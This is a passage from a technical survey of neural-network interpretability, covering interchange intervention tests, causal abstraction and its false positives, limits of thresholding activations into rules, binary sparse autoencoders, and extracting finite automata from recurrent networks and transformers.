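An interchange intervention avoids an arbitrary choice by taking the value from another real input. It has four steps:

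1. Run the network on one input, the source, and record the activation behind the symbol.
2. Run the network on another input, the base, but replace this activation with the one from the source.
3. Apply the rule to the base, but give the symbol the value it has for the source.
4. Check whether the network and the rule give the same output.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the rules and the network give the same output. It resembles fidelity, but is measured on altered runs of the network instead of ordinary ones.

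This test can tell apart rules that fidelity cannot. When h2 is always twice h1, four different rules match the two-unit network perfectly. The table shows what happens when we swap one activation at a time. The first two rows use a base with (h1, h2) = (0.8, 1.6) and a source with (0.3, 0.6). The last two use a base with (0.6, 1.2) and a source with (0.1, 0.2).

| Change | 2·h1 + h2 | Network | h1 rule | h2 rule | AND rule | OR rule |
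|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 from 0.8 to 0.3 | 2.2 | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| h2 from 1.6 to 0.6 | 2.2 | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| h1 from 0.6 to 0.1 | 1.4 | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| h2 from 1.2 to 0.2 | 1.4 | no | yes | no | no | yes |

Each rule is right in two of the four cases. If we swap activations between many random pairs of inputs, with h1 spread evenly over its range, each rule scores 75%. Swapping one activation creates the combinations missing from the data, so this score equals the rule's fidelity when h1 and h2 are independent. The test shows that none of the four rules describes the weighted sum the network computes.

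The score needs a baseline for the same reason fidelity does. If swapping a symbol changes the rule's output in only 10% of pairs, an activation with no effect on the network could still score 90%. It is therefore better to report a separate score for the pairs where the rule predicts a change.

The theory behind this test is called causal abstraction. According to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), researchers need such a theory to avoid "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings. Roughly, a simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if matching changes to the two always have matching effects. A set of rules is a simple algorithm whose internal values are binary symbols.

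### When the test is too easy to pass

The test requires a map from each internal value of the algorithm to something in the network. The map is obvious for a rule about unit 7, but a concept may be spread over many units, so researchers often train a map to find it. This map converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. Researchers swap one or more of these coordinates, then convert the result back into activations. Distributed alignment search, a widely used method, trains the map so that the network's outputs after each swap match the algorithm's.

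Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. A flexible enough map can then link each set of activations to its input and replace them with activations that lead to whatever output the algorithm requires, so the match comes from the map rather than the network.

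They also tried this on language models of up to 410 million parameters. The model reads a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other, and it has to name the recipient. The algorithm has one internal value, which records whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned. With a flexible map, the interchange intervention accuracy was 100% even for models with random weights, which had learned nothing.

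One partial remedy is to test the map on new material. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the map no longer worked. A second is to allow only linear maps, which combine activations by weighted sums. In the largest model, the scores of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. But these maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may have learned part of the task too.

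Using only linear maps could miss information that a network stores nonlinearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store information this way, but that nobody had yet found such a causal variable in a pretrained large language model.

Even linear maps can produce false positives. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are".

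Now suppose a map combines the gender neuron and the number direction into one diagonal coordinate, (gender + number)/√2. Suppose also that the gender neuron is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and that the number direction is −1 for both. Negative values of the number direction lead to "is" and positive ones to "are". Copying the diagonal coordinate from a sentence about a woman into one about a man raises both values by 3. The number direction goes from −1 to 2, so the model switches from "is" to "are". The test would wrongly suggest that the model uses gender to choose between singular and plural verbs.

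The researchers call such a combination a parasite feature. They found examples in pretrained models by training linear maps on two tasks, grammatical agreement and the addition of two-digit numbers. They conclude that a faithful feature must pass the intervention test, but that passing is not enough to show a feature is faithful.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much such cases matter. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues warned that interventions can create "interpretability illusions" by activating a normally dormant part of the network. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues answered that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under that definition, and that the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their maps. Parasite features are harder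 to dismiss in this way, because the model normally uses the direction that changes the output, and the map connects that direction to an unrelated concept.

Passing the test also may not show where the network stores a value. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that two models can agree exactly under matching interventions, but this agreement may not show which part of the network represents each of the algorithm's variables.

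Rules about individual units avoid much of this trouble because they don't require a trained map. In the example with the extra neuron, swapping that neuron alone would leave the verb unchanged, so the test would correctly reject a rule that used it. SAE features are an intermediate case, since they do require a trained map, but it is trained to reconstruct activations rather than to pass the test. However, testing single units can also reject a concept that the network uses, if many units represent it and changing one is not enough to change the output.

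## What is lost when an activation is cut at a threshold?

Some of the disagreement between rules and a network comes from the thresholds themselves, and no rule can remove it. Here are two states of the two-unit network, with the midpoint thresholds of 0.5 for h1 and 1 for h2:

| h1 | h2 | "h1 is above 0.5" | "h2 is above 1" | 2·h1 + h2 | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | true | false | 1.3 | no |
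| 0.9 | 0.9 | true | false | 2.7 | yes |

Thresholding can turn two activation states into the same symbols even when the network gives different outputs for them. A rule's output depends only on the symbols, so any rule gives the same answer for both states and is wrong about one of them. A longer rule would not help, because thresholding has already removed the information that distinguishes the states.

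### The highest possible fidelity

Collisions put a ceiling on fidelity. For each pattern of symbols, a rule can do no better than give the output that the network gives most often for that pattern. So

highest fidelity = Σ over patterns s of P(s) × (share of the network's commonest output among inputs with pattern s)

P(s) is the share of inputs that have pattern s. If h1 and h2 are spread evenly and independently over their ranges, the midpoint thresholds give this result:

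| h1 symbol | h2 symbol | Share of inputs | Network outputs "yes" on | Best rule is right on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | 25% | none of them | 25% |
| true | false | 25% | half of them | 12.5% |
| false | true | 25% | half of them | 12.5% |
| true | true | 25% | all of them | 25% |

The last column adds up to 75%. The AND rule and the OR rule both have 75% fidelity on these inputs, so no rule using these symbols can match the network more often.

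Moving the thresholds to 2/3 for h1 and 4/3 for h2 raises the maximum to 83.3%, which the OR rule reaches. The AND rule also reaches 83.3% with thresholds of 1/3 for h1 and 2/3 for h2, and no pair of thresholds does better.

The same calculation works on recorded activations, and it can show why a set of rules has low fidelity. If the rules have a fidelity of 75% and the ceiling is 76%, a better rule learner could gain at most one percentage point. With a ceiling of 98%, most of the loss comes from the rules rather than the symbols. The ceiling is only meaningful when each pattern occurs many times. If every input has its own pattern, the ceiling is 100% on those inputs but doesn't indicate how well rules could do on new ones. A fairer version picks each pattern's most common output on half of the inputs and checks it on the other half.

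Spanioli and David counted how many examples collide, but that count can be much larger than the number of errors the best rule makes. If 99 examples of one class share a pattern with a single example of the other, all 100 count as colliding, yet the best rule is wrong on only one of them.

### More thresholds and more patterns

Adding thresholds to each unit reduces the error, but slowly. Halving h2 makes both activations run from 0 to 1, so the possible states fill a square, and the network switches from "no" to "yes" along a diagonal. Every threshold is a vertical or horizontal line, so a rule can only approximate the diagonal with a staircase.

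The smallest possible error with m thresholds per unit follows in four steps:

1. There are 2m lines, and each crosses the diagonal once. They cut it into at most 2m + 1 pieces.
2. Around each piece, draw a small square that has the piece as its own diagonal. No threshold passes through this square, so all the states inside it have the same symbols. The network outputs "yes" on one half of it and "no" on the other, so any rule is wrong on half.
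3. If the square has width d, the rule is wrong on an area of d²/2. The widths add up to 1, so the total error is smallest when they are all equal to 1/(2m + 1).
4. The least error is therefore (2m + 1) × ½ × 1/(2m + 1)² = 1/(2(2m + 1)).

A staircase reaches this limit if its vertical and horizontal lines alternate along the diagonal, crossing it at equally spaced points. Evenly spaced thresholds give a larger error because each line for h1 then meets the diagonal at the same point as a line for h2. This leaves only m + 1 pieces and an error of 1/(2(m + 1)).

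| Thresholds per unit | Symbol patterns | Highest fidelity, best thresholds | Highest fidelity, evenly spaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 9 | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| 5 | 36 | 95.5% | 91.7% |
| 10 | 121 | 97.6% | 95.5% |
| 25 | 676 | 99.0% | 98.1% |

Reaching 99% fidelity takes 25 thresholds per unit. The resulting rule approximates the diagonal boundary with a staircase of 26 conditions joined by OR, and a reader would have to notice that together they approximate one weighted sum. These figures assume that the activations are evenly spread. If they form clumps away from the diagonal, a single well-placed threshold per unit may lose no fidelity.

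A group of n units with m thresholds each has (m + 1)ⁿ possible patterns. Ten units with one threshold each have 1,024, while ten units with 25 thresholds each have about 141 trillion. Most of those 141 trillion patterns will never occur in any dataset, so a rule learner has to predict the network's output for them without examples.

### Concepts spread over many units

The losses do not average out when a network uses many units. Suppose a network outputs "yes" when the average of 100 activations is above 0.5, and the activations are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a threshold of 0.5 on every unit, the best rule outputs "yes" when more than half of the symbols are true. This rule has a fidelity of about 83%, and writing it in disjunctive normal form would take about 10²⁹ ANDs.

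Shorter rules do much worse. The best rule over ten of the units has a fidelity of about 59%, and a rule over one unit has about 53%, barely better than guessing. Someone who tested the units one by one might conclude that the layer contains almost no information about the output, even though the layer determines the output completely.

*Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* describes something similar in networks trained to recognize handwritten digits. The researchers searched for M-of-N rules that predict each unit's symbol from the symbols one layer earlier. The third of four layers was hard to describe even when they allowed rules of any length. The researchers think that many of its inputs are too weak individually to be included in a rule, but have a large effect together.

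In the first two layers, a tanh network had about the same minimum error as a ReLU network, but its rules could be much shorter and still come close to that minimum. The researchers suggest that because tanh units saturate, they have fewer weakly relevant inputs.

The last layer was much easier to describe with rules. Across three image datasets, short rules predicted its units with an accuracy of 98.7% to 99.9%. This is clearly better than the 90% accuracy of a rule that always predicts "not this class" when there are ten equally common classes. The exception was a network whose earlier layers had learned to reconstruct images before the last layer learned to classify them. The search found no M-of-N rule of any length that described this network's last layer accurately. But it tried only some of the possible M-of-N rules, so a rule it didn't try, perhaps of another form, might have done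 better.

### Errors that build up across layers

DeepRED's rules represent every layer with symbols, so errors can build up from one layer to the next. Suppose a network passes a single yes-or-no decision through its layers, and each layer's rules flip the symbol for that decision on 5% of inputs, independently of the other layers. Two flips cancel out, but the final symbol is wrong on about 20% of inputs after five layers and 33% after ten.

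The layerwise study kept such errors out of its results by giving each layer's rules the network's real activations from the layer before, so its accuracy figures apply to one layer at a time. Its rules would also be hard to join into a chain, because it chose the input thresholds separately for each unit it explained. One rule might use "unit 7 is above 0.2" and another "unit 7 is above 0.9", while the rule for unit 7 predicts only whether it is above 0.4. A chain needs a single threshold for unit 7, which may suit neither of the later rules.

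Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues expected ECLAIRE to beat DeepRED partly because DeepRED nests one approximation inside another for every layer and ECLAIRE does not. They also tested REM-D, an optimized version of DeepRED that still nests its approximations. On XOR, where the network had three hidden layers, REM-D's fidelity was 88.2% and ECLAIRE's was 91.4%. On MiniBooNE, where it had five, REM-D's was 87.3% and ECLAIRE's was 94.6%. We would expect this wider gap if errors build up with depth, but it is weak evidence because the tasks differ and REM-D could finish MiniBooNE in time only with heavily pruned trees, which also lower fidelity.

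Even a single substitution adds some error. Hemker and colleagues say this is why CGXPLAIN keeps a rewritten rule only if it improves the result.

### Keeping the decision but losing the amount

How much a threshold loses also depends on what the symbols are used to predict. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) studied a block of 3,072 neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, which processes each token separately. A simple linear formula predicts the block's output well for some tokens but not for others.

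Balogh used eight neurons to predict whether a token was in the quarter of tokens for which the linear formula did worst. The predictions were 79.2% accurate when each neuron was reduced to on or off at a threshold of 0.1, and 78.8% accurate with the original activations. Balogh concludes that the threshold loses essentially nothing for this decision. But always answering "no" would be right about 75% of the time, so the original activations held little information about the decision that the threshold could lose.

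The threshold mattered more when the task was to predict the size of the block's output. The original activations explained 36% of the variation and the symbols only 22%.

Balogh also found a neuron that behaved like a switch, in that it was almost never on at the same time as any of seven others. But setting that neuron to zero changed the model's perplexity by less than 0.1%, so the pattern indicates what the block is doing without controlling it. The pattern did not clearly reappear in two larger GPT-2 models, and Balogh suggests that the small model's limited capacity may have caused it.

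### Training features to be on or off

Instead of cutting activations after training, one could train features that have only two values. Quirke and colleagues did this by modifying a common type of SAE, which calculates an activation for each feature, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to 0. The binary version changes the remaining activations to 1 before rebuilding the model's activations:

rebuilt activations = W_dec · Binarise(TopK(W_enc · x + b_enc)) + b_dec

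Here x is the model's activations, and the two Ws and two bs are the autoencoder's learned weights and biases. A feature always adds the same amount when it is on, so interpreting it doesn't require deciding whether an activation of 0.01 means the same thing as one of 10. Most of the experiments applied this change to transcoders.

The researchers trained binary and ordinary versions on the activations of SmolLM2-135M, a small language model. To score how interpretable a feature was, they had Llama 3.1 write a description of it. They then tested whether Llama could use the description to tell 50 texts that turned the feature on from 50 random texts that did not. The results were mixed:

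- On average, the binary features were at least as interpretable as the ordinary ones in every layer tested.
- The binary versions rebuilt activations less accurately, and putting the rebuilt activations into the language model did more damage to its predictions.
- More of the binary features were on for a large share of tokens. In one layer, the most frequent was on for over half of all tokens, whereas no ordinary feature was on for more than 10%. These very frequent features tended to be hard to interpret.
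- When the researchers weighted each feature by how often it was on, the binary features lost their advantage, and the ordinary ones scored slightly better.

Weighting can make this much difference even if only a few features are bad. Suppose 99 features score 0.9 and are each on for 1% of tokens, while one scores 0.3 and is on for 50%. The plain average is 0.89, but the weighted average is 0.70. The weighted average is better for explaining everything a layer does. Someone who needs only a few clear symbols for a rule can avoid the worst features, so the plain average may be more relevant to them.

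Quirke and colleagues think that information normally stored in low activations moved into the high-frequency features. If so, they suspect that polysemanticity, where one feature responds to several unrelated things, may be impossible to remove completely. They say they cannot prove this, and they do not show that the high-frequency features carry the same information as the low activations did. They conclude that they cannot recommend binary features for most purposes.

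Their other results are more favorable to binary features than this conclusion suggests. On the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, binary features stayed ahead after weighting (0.80 against 0.66 on one test and 0.70 against 0.67 on another), though this was a single training run. Another test measured how well a few features could detect a given concept, which is close to what a rule needs. According to the text, binary features did worse on this test before extra training, but in the published table they are ahead in three of the four layers.

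The interpretability scores may be too high for both kinds of feature. One binary feature with perfect scores responded to words such as "search" but was off for some instances of the same word. The test missed this because it used randomly chosen "off" texts. The researchers also used only one dataset, and some of their autoencoders had many features that were never on.

Training binary features differently may avoid the high-frequency ones. In *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025) added a penalty for features that are on too often or that vary together. They report sparse activity with no high-frequency features in Llama 3.2 models, and no significant extra loss of information compared with ordinary autoencoders. But in all five layers they tested, reconstruction error was 25% to 100% higher than with the type of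 SAE Quirke and colleagues started from, and the average interpretability score was lower.

Cho and colleagues also tested features with more than two levels by grouping the binary values so that each feature's strength was a number of one to four bits. Compared with one bit, two bits reduced the reconstruction error by 30%, and four bits, which allow 16 levels, reduced it by 40%. The number of active features fell by almost half. Cho and colleagues think that binary autoencoders split continuous quantities into several features, and that extra bits merge them again. The staircase is similar, because several on/off symbols have to represent one continuous quantity.

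### Symbols without thresholds

Quirke and colleagues suggest that it may be impossible to break a network's activations down completely into separate, meaningful parts. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, found that language models do represent some inputs as combinations of symbols. They describe an input as a set of pairs, each with a filler, such as the word "cats", and a role, such as "subject". Every filler and every role has its own list of numbers, f or r, and a formula combines them:

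representation = W(Σ_i f_i ⊗ r_i) + b

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in f_i by every number in r_i, and W and b turn the sum of these products into a list of the right length. "Cats" has different products as a subject than as an object, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get different representations.

The researchers fitted this formula to a network's representations, then replaced those representations with the formula's outputs. In the language model GPT-OSS-20b, they did this in every layer for every part of the input that varied between examples. On six tasks involving arithmetic, logic, code and grammar, the model's average accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points.

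This comparison measures accuracy, not fidelity. On five of the tasks, the original model was right at least 94% of the time, so both versions must have given the same correct answer on at least 85% of examples. On the logic task, the original was right only 76% of the time, and both versions could have been right on as few as half of the examples.

Editing the representations gives stronger evidence that the model uses this structure. For the input −2 + 3 × −4, the researchers subtracted the product for "3" in its position and added the product for "8". The model should then answer −34 instead of −14. Edits of this type worked about 98% of the time, and the average success rate across 31 types of edit was 90%.

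The structure is symbolic, in that a word either is or isn't the subject, but the network represents it with lists of continuous numbers. Each edit changes every number in the representation, and no unit stands for "cats is the subject", so the structure doesn't correspond to a threshold on any one unit.

A layer with two units can show how symbols may be exact even though thresholds on single units fail to find them. Suppose the layer stores two true-or-false facts, A and B, as their sum and difference, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

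| A | B | Unit 1 (A + B) | Unit 2 (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | 0 | 0 |
| true | false | 1 | 1 |
| false | true | 1 | −1 |
| true | true | 2 | 0 |

One threshold on each unit cannot separate all four rows. A threshold on unit 1 can split off only the first row or the last, and a threshold on unit 2 can divide the remaining three into only two groups. But unit 1 plus unit 2 is always 2A, and unit 1 minus unit 2 is always 2B, so a threshold of 1 on each of these combinations recovers A and B exactly. Similarly, a threshold of 2 on 2·h1 + h2 reproduces the two-unit network, although the resulting symbol is just the network's answer.

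Discarding the continuous detail can even help. McCoy and colleagues trained a second network to reconstruct a sentence from GPT-OSS's representation of the period at its end. The network reconstructed 71% of complex sentences exactly from the model's real middle-layer representations, and 96% from the formula's approximations. The researchers conclude that the model follows the symbolic structure only approximately, and that the formula removes deviations that had interfered with the reconstruction. They think these deviations may be useful elsewhere, such as in handling the fuzzier aspects of language.

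The formula describes how the model represents an input, not how it computes an answer from that representation, so it provides no IF-THEN rules. The researchers also had to specify the fillers and roles in advance, and they chose tasks in which each symbol is either fully present or fully absent. They note that the formula could be extended to partially present fillers, but they did not test this. Their results therefore don't show whether on/off symbols could capture how a model represents a matter of degree, such as how threatening a message is.

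## Would other thresholds have produced different rules?

Changing the thresholds can change the rules as well as how closely they fit the network. For the two-unit network with evenly spread activations, the AND rule and the OR rule can both reach the highest fidelity possible with one threshold per unit, but at different thresholds. We therefore can't use fidelity to tell whether the network needs both units to be on or only one, and the choice between AND and OR depends on whoever set the thresholds.

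Researchers have argued about this problem since the early 1990s, mostly over recurrent networks.

### From hidden states to an automaton

Researchers often train recurrent networks, which update a hidden state (a list of activations) after each symbol, to accept strings that follow a pattern and reject all others. They then try to describe the network as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and a rule for moving between them. For example, this automaton accepts strings that consist of "ab" repeated any number of times:

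| Current state | If the next symbol is a | If the next symbol is b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (start, accepting) | go to state 2 | reject |
| 2 | reject | go to state 1 |

Each cell is an IF-THEN rule, such as IF the state is 1 AND the next symbol is a THEN go to state 2. Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network*, describe a common way to extract an automaton:

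1. Run the network on many strings and record its hidden state after each symbol.
2. Divide the hidden states into regions, for example with k-means, and treat each region as one state of the automaton.
3. For each region and symbol, record which region the network enters next.
4. Use a majority vote to decide which regions are accepting.
5. Merge any states that no further symbols could tell apart.

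The boundaries between regions do the same job as thresholds, and someone has to choose them or choose the algorithm that does.

### Kolen's two objections

In *Fool's Gold* (1993), Kolen argued that this procedure can produce an automaton even when the network doesn't work like one. He used the standard definition from automata theory, in which two situations are the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for all possible future inputs. Hidden states that are close together do not always meet this condition.

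Kolen's first example is a network of three tanh units that runs without input. It outputs A when the first unit is below 0 and B otherwise. He started it from 1,000 hidden states inside a ball of radius 0.01, all of which gave the output A. After 17 steps, some gave A and others B. After about 50 steps, they had spread over the whole range of states the network visits.

A simpler example of his shows why smaller regions would not help. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop the whole-number part, and repeat. Then divide the range into thirds, called A, B and C:

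| Region | Numbers in it | Next region |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 1/3 | A or B |
| B | 1/3 to 2/3 | C or A |
| C | 2/3 to 1 | B or C |

Knowing a number's region isn't enough to determine the next region, even though the number itself determines the next number. Dividing the range into sixths leaves the same problem, because doubling stretches each sixth to cover two sixths. A finite automaton needs a single next state, and choosing one by majority vote would ignore up to half of the cases.

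Kolen's three-unit network had no input and no task, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it does in trained networks. He thinks clustering works better in networks without recurrence, because each layer keeps nearby activations close together.

His second objection is about the number of regions. Imagine a white dot on a spinning wheel. An observer checks the dot at regular intervals and writes "r" if it is to the right of a dividing line and "l" if it is to the left. At 21 checks per turn, the observer writes about ten r's, then about ten l's. At other speeds the runs are longer or shorter, but the two runs in a turn never differ in length by more than one.

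No finite automaton can recognize exactly the set of sequences from wheels at all possible speeds, because it would have to remember a run of any length. The set is a context-free language, which a machine can recognize if it has a stack, a memory where it can add and remove items only at the top. The machine adds an item for each r and removes one for each l.

If the observer instead divides the circle into three regions, each turn gives a run of r's, a run of c's and a run of l's, all of nearly equal length. These strings form a context-sensitive language, which a machine with one stack can no longer recognize, because matching the c's against the r's uses up the record needed for the l's. The wheels have not changed, so the extra complexity comes entirely from the observer's choice of regions.

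This example depends on pooling wheels of different speeds. A wheel with one fixed speed produces at most three different sentences, each a run of r's followed by a run of l's, which a finite automaton can recognize. The comparison with a trained network is also imperfect, because training fixes the boundary between "accept" and "reject" and an observer can choose only the regions inside the network.

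Kolen accepted extraction only when an engineer trains a network to find an automaton and then throws the network away, since how the network worked may not matter in that case. This is the first of Zhou's two goals, where the rules only have to be accurate. The objections apply when the automaton is supposed to explain the network.

### Training networks to have separate states

One way to avoid Kolen's first objection is to train a network whose hidden states stay in tight groups. Das and Mozer, in *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction*, observed that ordinary recurrent networks often drift from one state to another, especially on strings longer than those in training. Their system, DOLCE, replaces each hidden state during training with a weighted average of learned centers:

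new state = Σ_i c_i × P(center i | observed state)

Here c_i is the position of center i, and nearer centers get higher probabilities. Suppose one unit has an activation of 0.8 and two equally common centers, 0 and 1. If the assumed noise around each center has a standard deviation of 0.5, the new activation is 0.77. DOLCE reduces the assumed standard deviation as the network makes fewer errors. At 0.2, the new activation is 0.999, almost exactly at the center at 1.

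Das and Mozer tested DOLCE on the Tomita languages, seven patterns over two symbols that are the standard benchmark for this work. On new strings, it outperformed ordinary recurrent networks, networks whose states the researchers clustered after training, and networks with rigidly rounded states. DOLCE is a good way to build a network that matches an automaton, but we can't use it to find out whether an ordinary network matches one.

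Ordinary training may sometimes have a similar effect. In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) continued training networks after they classified every test string correctly. Automata then became easier to extract, and for six of the seven languages they tended to have fewer states before simplification. Merrill and Tsilivis suggest that the weights keep growing, which pushes tanh units towards −1 and 1. In the limit, such a network is a finite automaton. How far Kolen's first objection applies to a network may therefore depend on how long it has trained.

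### Splitting states only when the network requires it

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) avoids fixing the regions in advance. It uses L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton from two types of query: whether a given string is accepted, and whether a proposed automaton is correct. Running the network on the string settles the first. For the second, the program compares the proposed automaton with a division of the network's hidden states into regions, which starts as a single region.

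If the automaton and the regions disagree about a string, the program runs the network on it to see which is wrong. If the automaton is wrong, L* uses the string as a counterexample to correct it, and if the regions are wrong, the program splits one of them. Every state in the final automaton is therefore there because some actual input required it, which is close to Kolen's definition of a state.

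Weiss and colleagues used this method to extract the correct automaton from a trained network for each of the seven Tomita languages, each in under two seconds. They also tried an older method that cuts every unit's range into two equal intervals. On their networks, the older method often produced more than 60,000 states and had not finished after 1,000 seconds. Its automata were often over 99% accurate on the long strings they covered, but this may only mean that nearly every hidden state had its own region.

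The method can also expose mistakes that ordinary tests miss. One network correctly classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings as valid or invalid email addresses, yet it accepted the invalid address "25.net". However, Weiss and colleagues could not extract a good automaton from this network. The last automaton L* completed had 134 states, and its accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. Even when the automaton and the regions agree, the network may classify some strings differently.

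Merrill and Tsilivis start from the opposite end, with too many states. Their program gives every beginning of every sample string its own state, then merges two states if the network accepts both or rejects both and their hidden states point in nearly the same direction. "Nearly" requires a threshold, κ. The program merges states only if the cosine of the angle between them is above 1 − κ. For the language of repeated "ab", the result depends heavily on κ:

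| κ | Automaton after merging |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 states, accepts only the empty string |
| 0.4 | 4 states, almost the smallest correct automaton |
| 0.01 | 11 states, correct but redundant |

Simplifying the 11-state automaton gives the correct two-state one. A strict threshold is safer here because a later step can merge equivalent states but can't separate states that the program has wrongly merged. With κ at 0.01, the method found the correct automaton for the first six Tomita languages. For the seventh, it averaged 99.6% accuracy and was exactly right in three of five runs. A k-means method also got the first six right but was 57% accurate on the seventh.

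*A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) found that extraction gets worse for most types of network as the Tomita languages become more complex. Dave and colleagues, who trained 3,600 networks, found that L* sometimes produced over 200 states for a language that needs four, while clustering usually produced fewer than ten. They concluded that clustering is more stable, especially when a network has not learned its language perfectly.

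This conclusion depends on whether the goal is to describe the language or the network. If a network has learned a four-state language imperfectly, a four-state automaton may describe the language better than it describes the network. Some of the 200 states may reflect real mistakes by the network. Clustering into a few regions would leave these out, much as Towell and Shavlik's rules left out their networks' errors.

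The agreement on easy cases also doesn't show how this network stores its states. Any pattern that a finite automaton can recognize has exactly one smallest automaton, apart from the names of its states. Methods that reproduce the network's outputs perfectly and then simplify must therefore all arrive at that automaton, whatever regions they used. They would arrive at the same one for any other network with the same outputs, even if it stored its states differently.

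### States in transformers

Unlike recurrent networks, transformers do not carry a hidden state from one token to the next, so researchers must decide what to treat as the state. In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) trained a recurrent network to imitate a BERT model, then used L* to extract automata from the recurrent network. The automata matched BERT perfectly on four Tomita languages and 97% of the time on a fifth. On the other two, which BERT had failed to learn, they matched it about 76% of the time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the automata's state transitions are more a "simulation" than a true picture of how the transformer works.

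In one of their results on parity, the recurrent network agreed with BERT on only 50% of strings, but the automaton extracted from that network agreed with BERT on 99.6%. BERT was right only half the time, so it may have given nearly every string the same answer, which a one-state automaton could copy.

Adriaensen and Maene object in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) that Zhang and colleagues' automata reflect the recurrent network's states, not the transformer's. They instead use the transformer's activations just before its output as the state. With one-layer transformers, they recovered the exact target machine in all three runs for five simple languages and in two of three runs for a sixth. For parity, which the transformers had learned only for short strings, the extracted machines agreed with the transformers on about 50% of long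 strings.

Recovering the right transitions doesn't show that a transformer learned them. X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained small transformers on sequences from a random process with four hidden states, then clustered their activations into four groups. The table shows how far the transitions between groups were from the true ones, where 0 is a perfect match. In the easy version, each symbol gives a strong clue to the hidden state.

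| Difficulty | Trained transformer | Untrained transformer | Shuffled states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

In the easy version, an untrained transformer gave nearly the same result as a trained one, because the untrained transformer's activations already reflect the recent symbols. Only the medium version shows a clear benefit from training. Comparing the trained transformer only with shuffled states would have suggested that it had learned the transitions in the easy version too.

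### Thousands of explanations for one small network

The same question arises for networks without recurrence. Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) whether only one explanation of a network passes the usual tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check almost every possible explanation.

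They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still computed XOR perfectly when everything else was removed. Then they searched for thresholds that turn each unit in a circuit into a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with the units that feed into it. They found 85 circuits with an average of about 536 logical readings each, for a total of 45,543.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two formulas for XOR and looking for units that could hold the intermediate results. They found 159 ways to place the formulas in the network that passed the interchange intervention test perfectly, including some for each formula.

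For one circuit in another XOR network, they list all 24 readings with their thresholds. These show how directly the thresholds determine the logic. Here are the two thresholds used for one unit in the first hidden layer:

| True inputs | "Above −0.003" | "Above 0.321" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | true | true |
| One | true | false |
| Both | false | false |

The symbol means "not both inputs are true" with the lower threshold and "neither input is true" with the higher one. The circuit's other first-layer unit also has one threshold for each meaning. XOR is true when "not both" is true and "neither" is false, so the circuit needs one symbol of each kind. In half of the 24 readings, the first unit's symbol means "not both" and the second's means "neither", and in the other half the meanings are swapped.

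The two halves both describe the units correctly, although they seem to contradict each other. Each unit has three levels, for zero, one or two true inputs, and a single threshold can divide these into only two groups. Allowing two thresholds per unit could capture both meanings.

Most of the remaining variety matters even less. The 24 readings use only six sets of thresholds, with four readings for each set. Those four differ only in what a gate would do with combinations of symbols that no input produces. The counts of circuits are probably inflated too, since adding a redundant connection to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit.

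The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of logical readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions. Language models are much larger than these networks but also perform many more tasks, so it is hard to predict which effect would be stronger in them.

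The problem seems to persist in larger networks. Méloux and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports similar non-uniqueness in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), which tests groups of neurons in language models from three families, finds that alternatives are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high.

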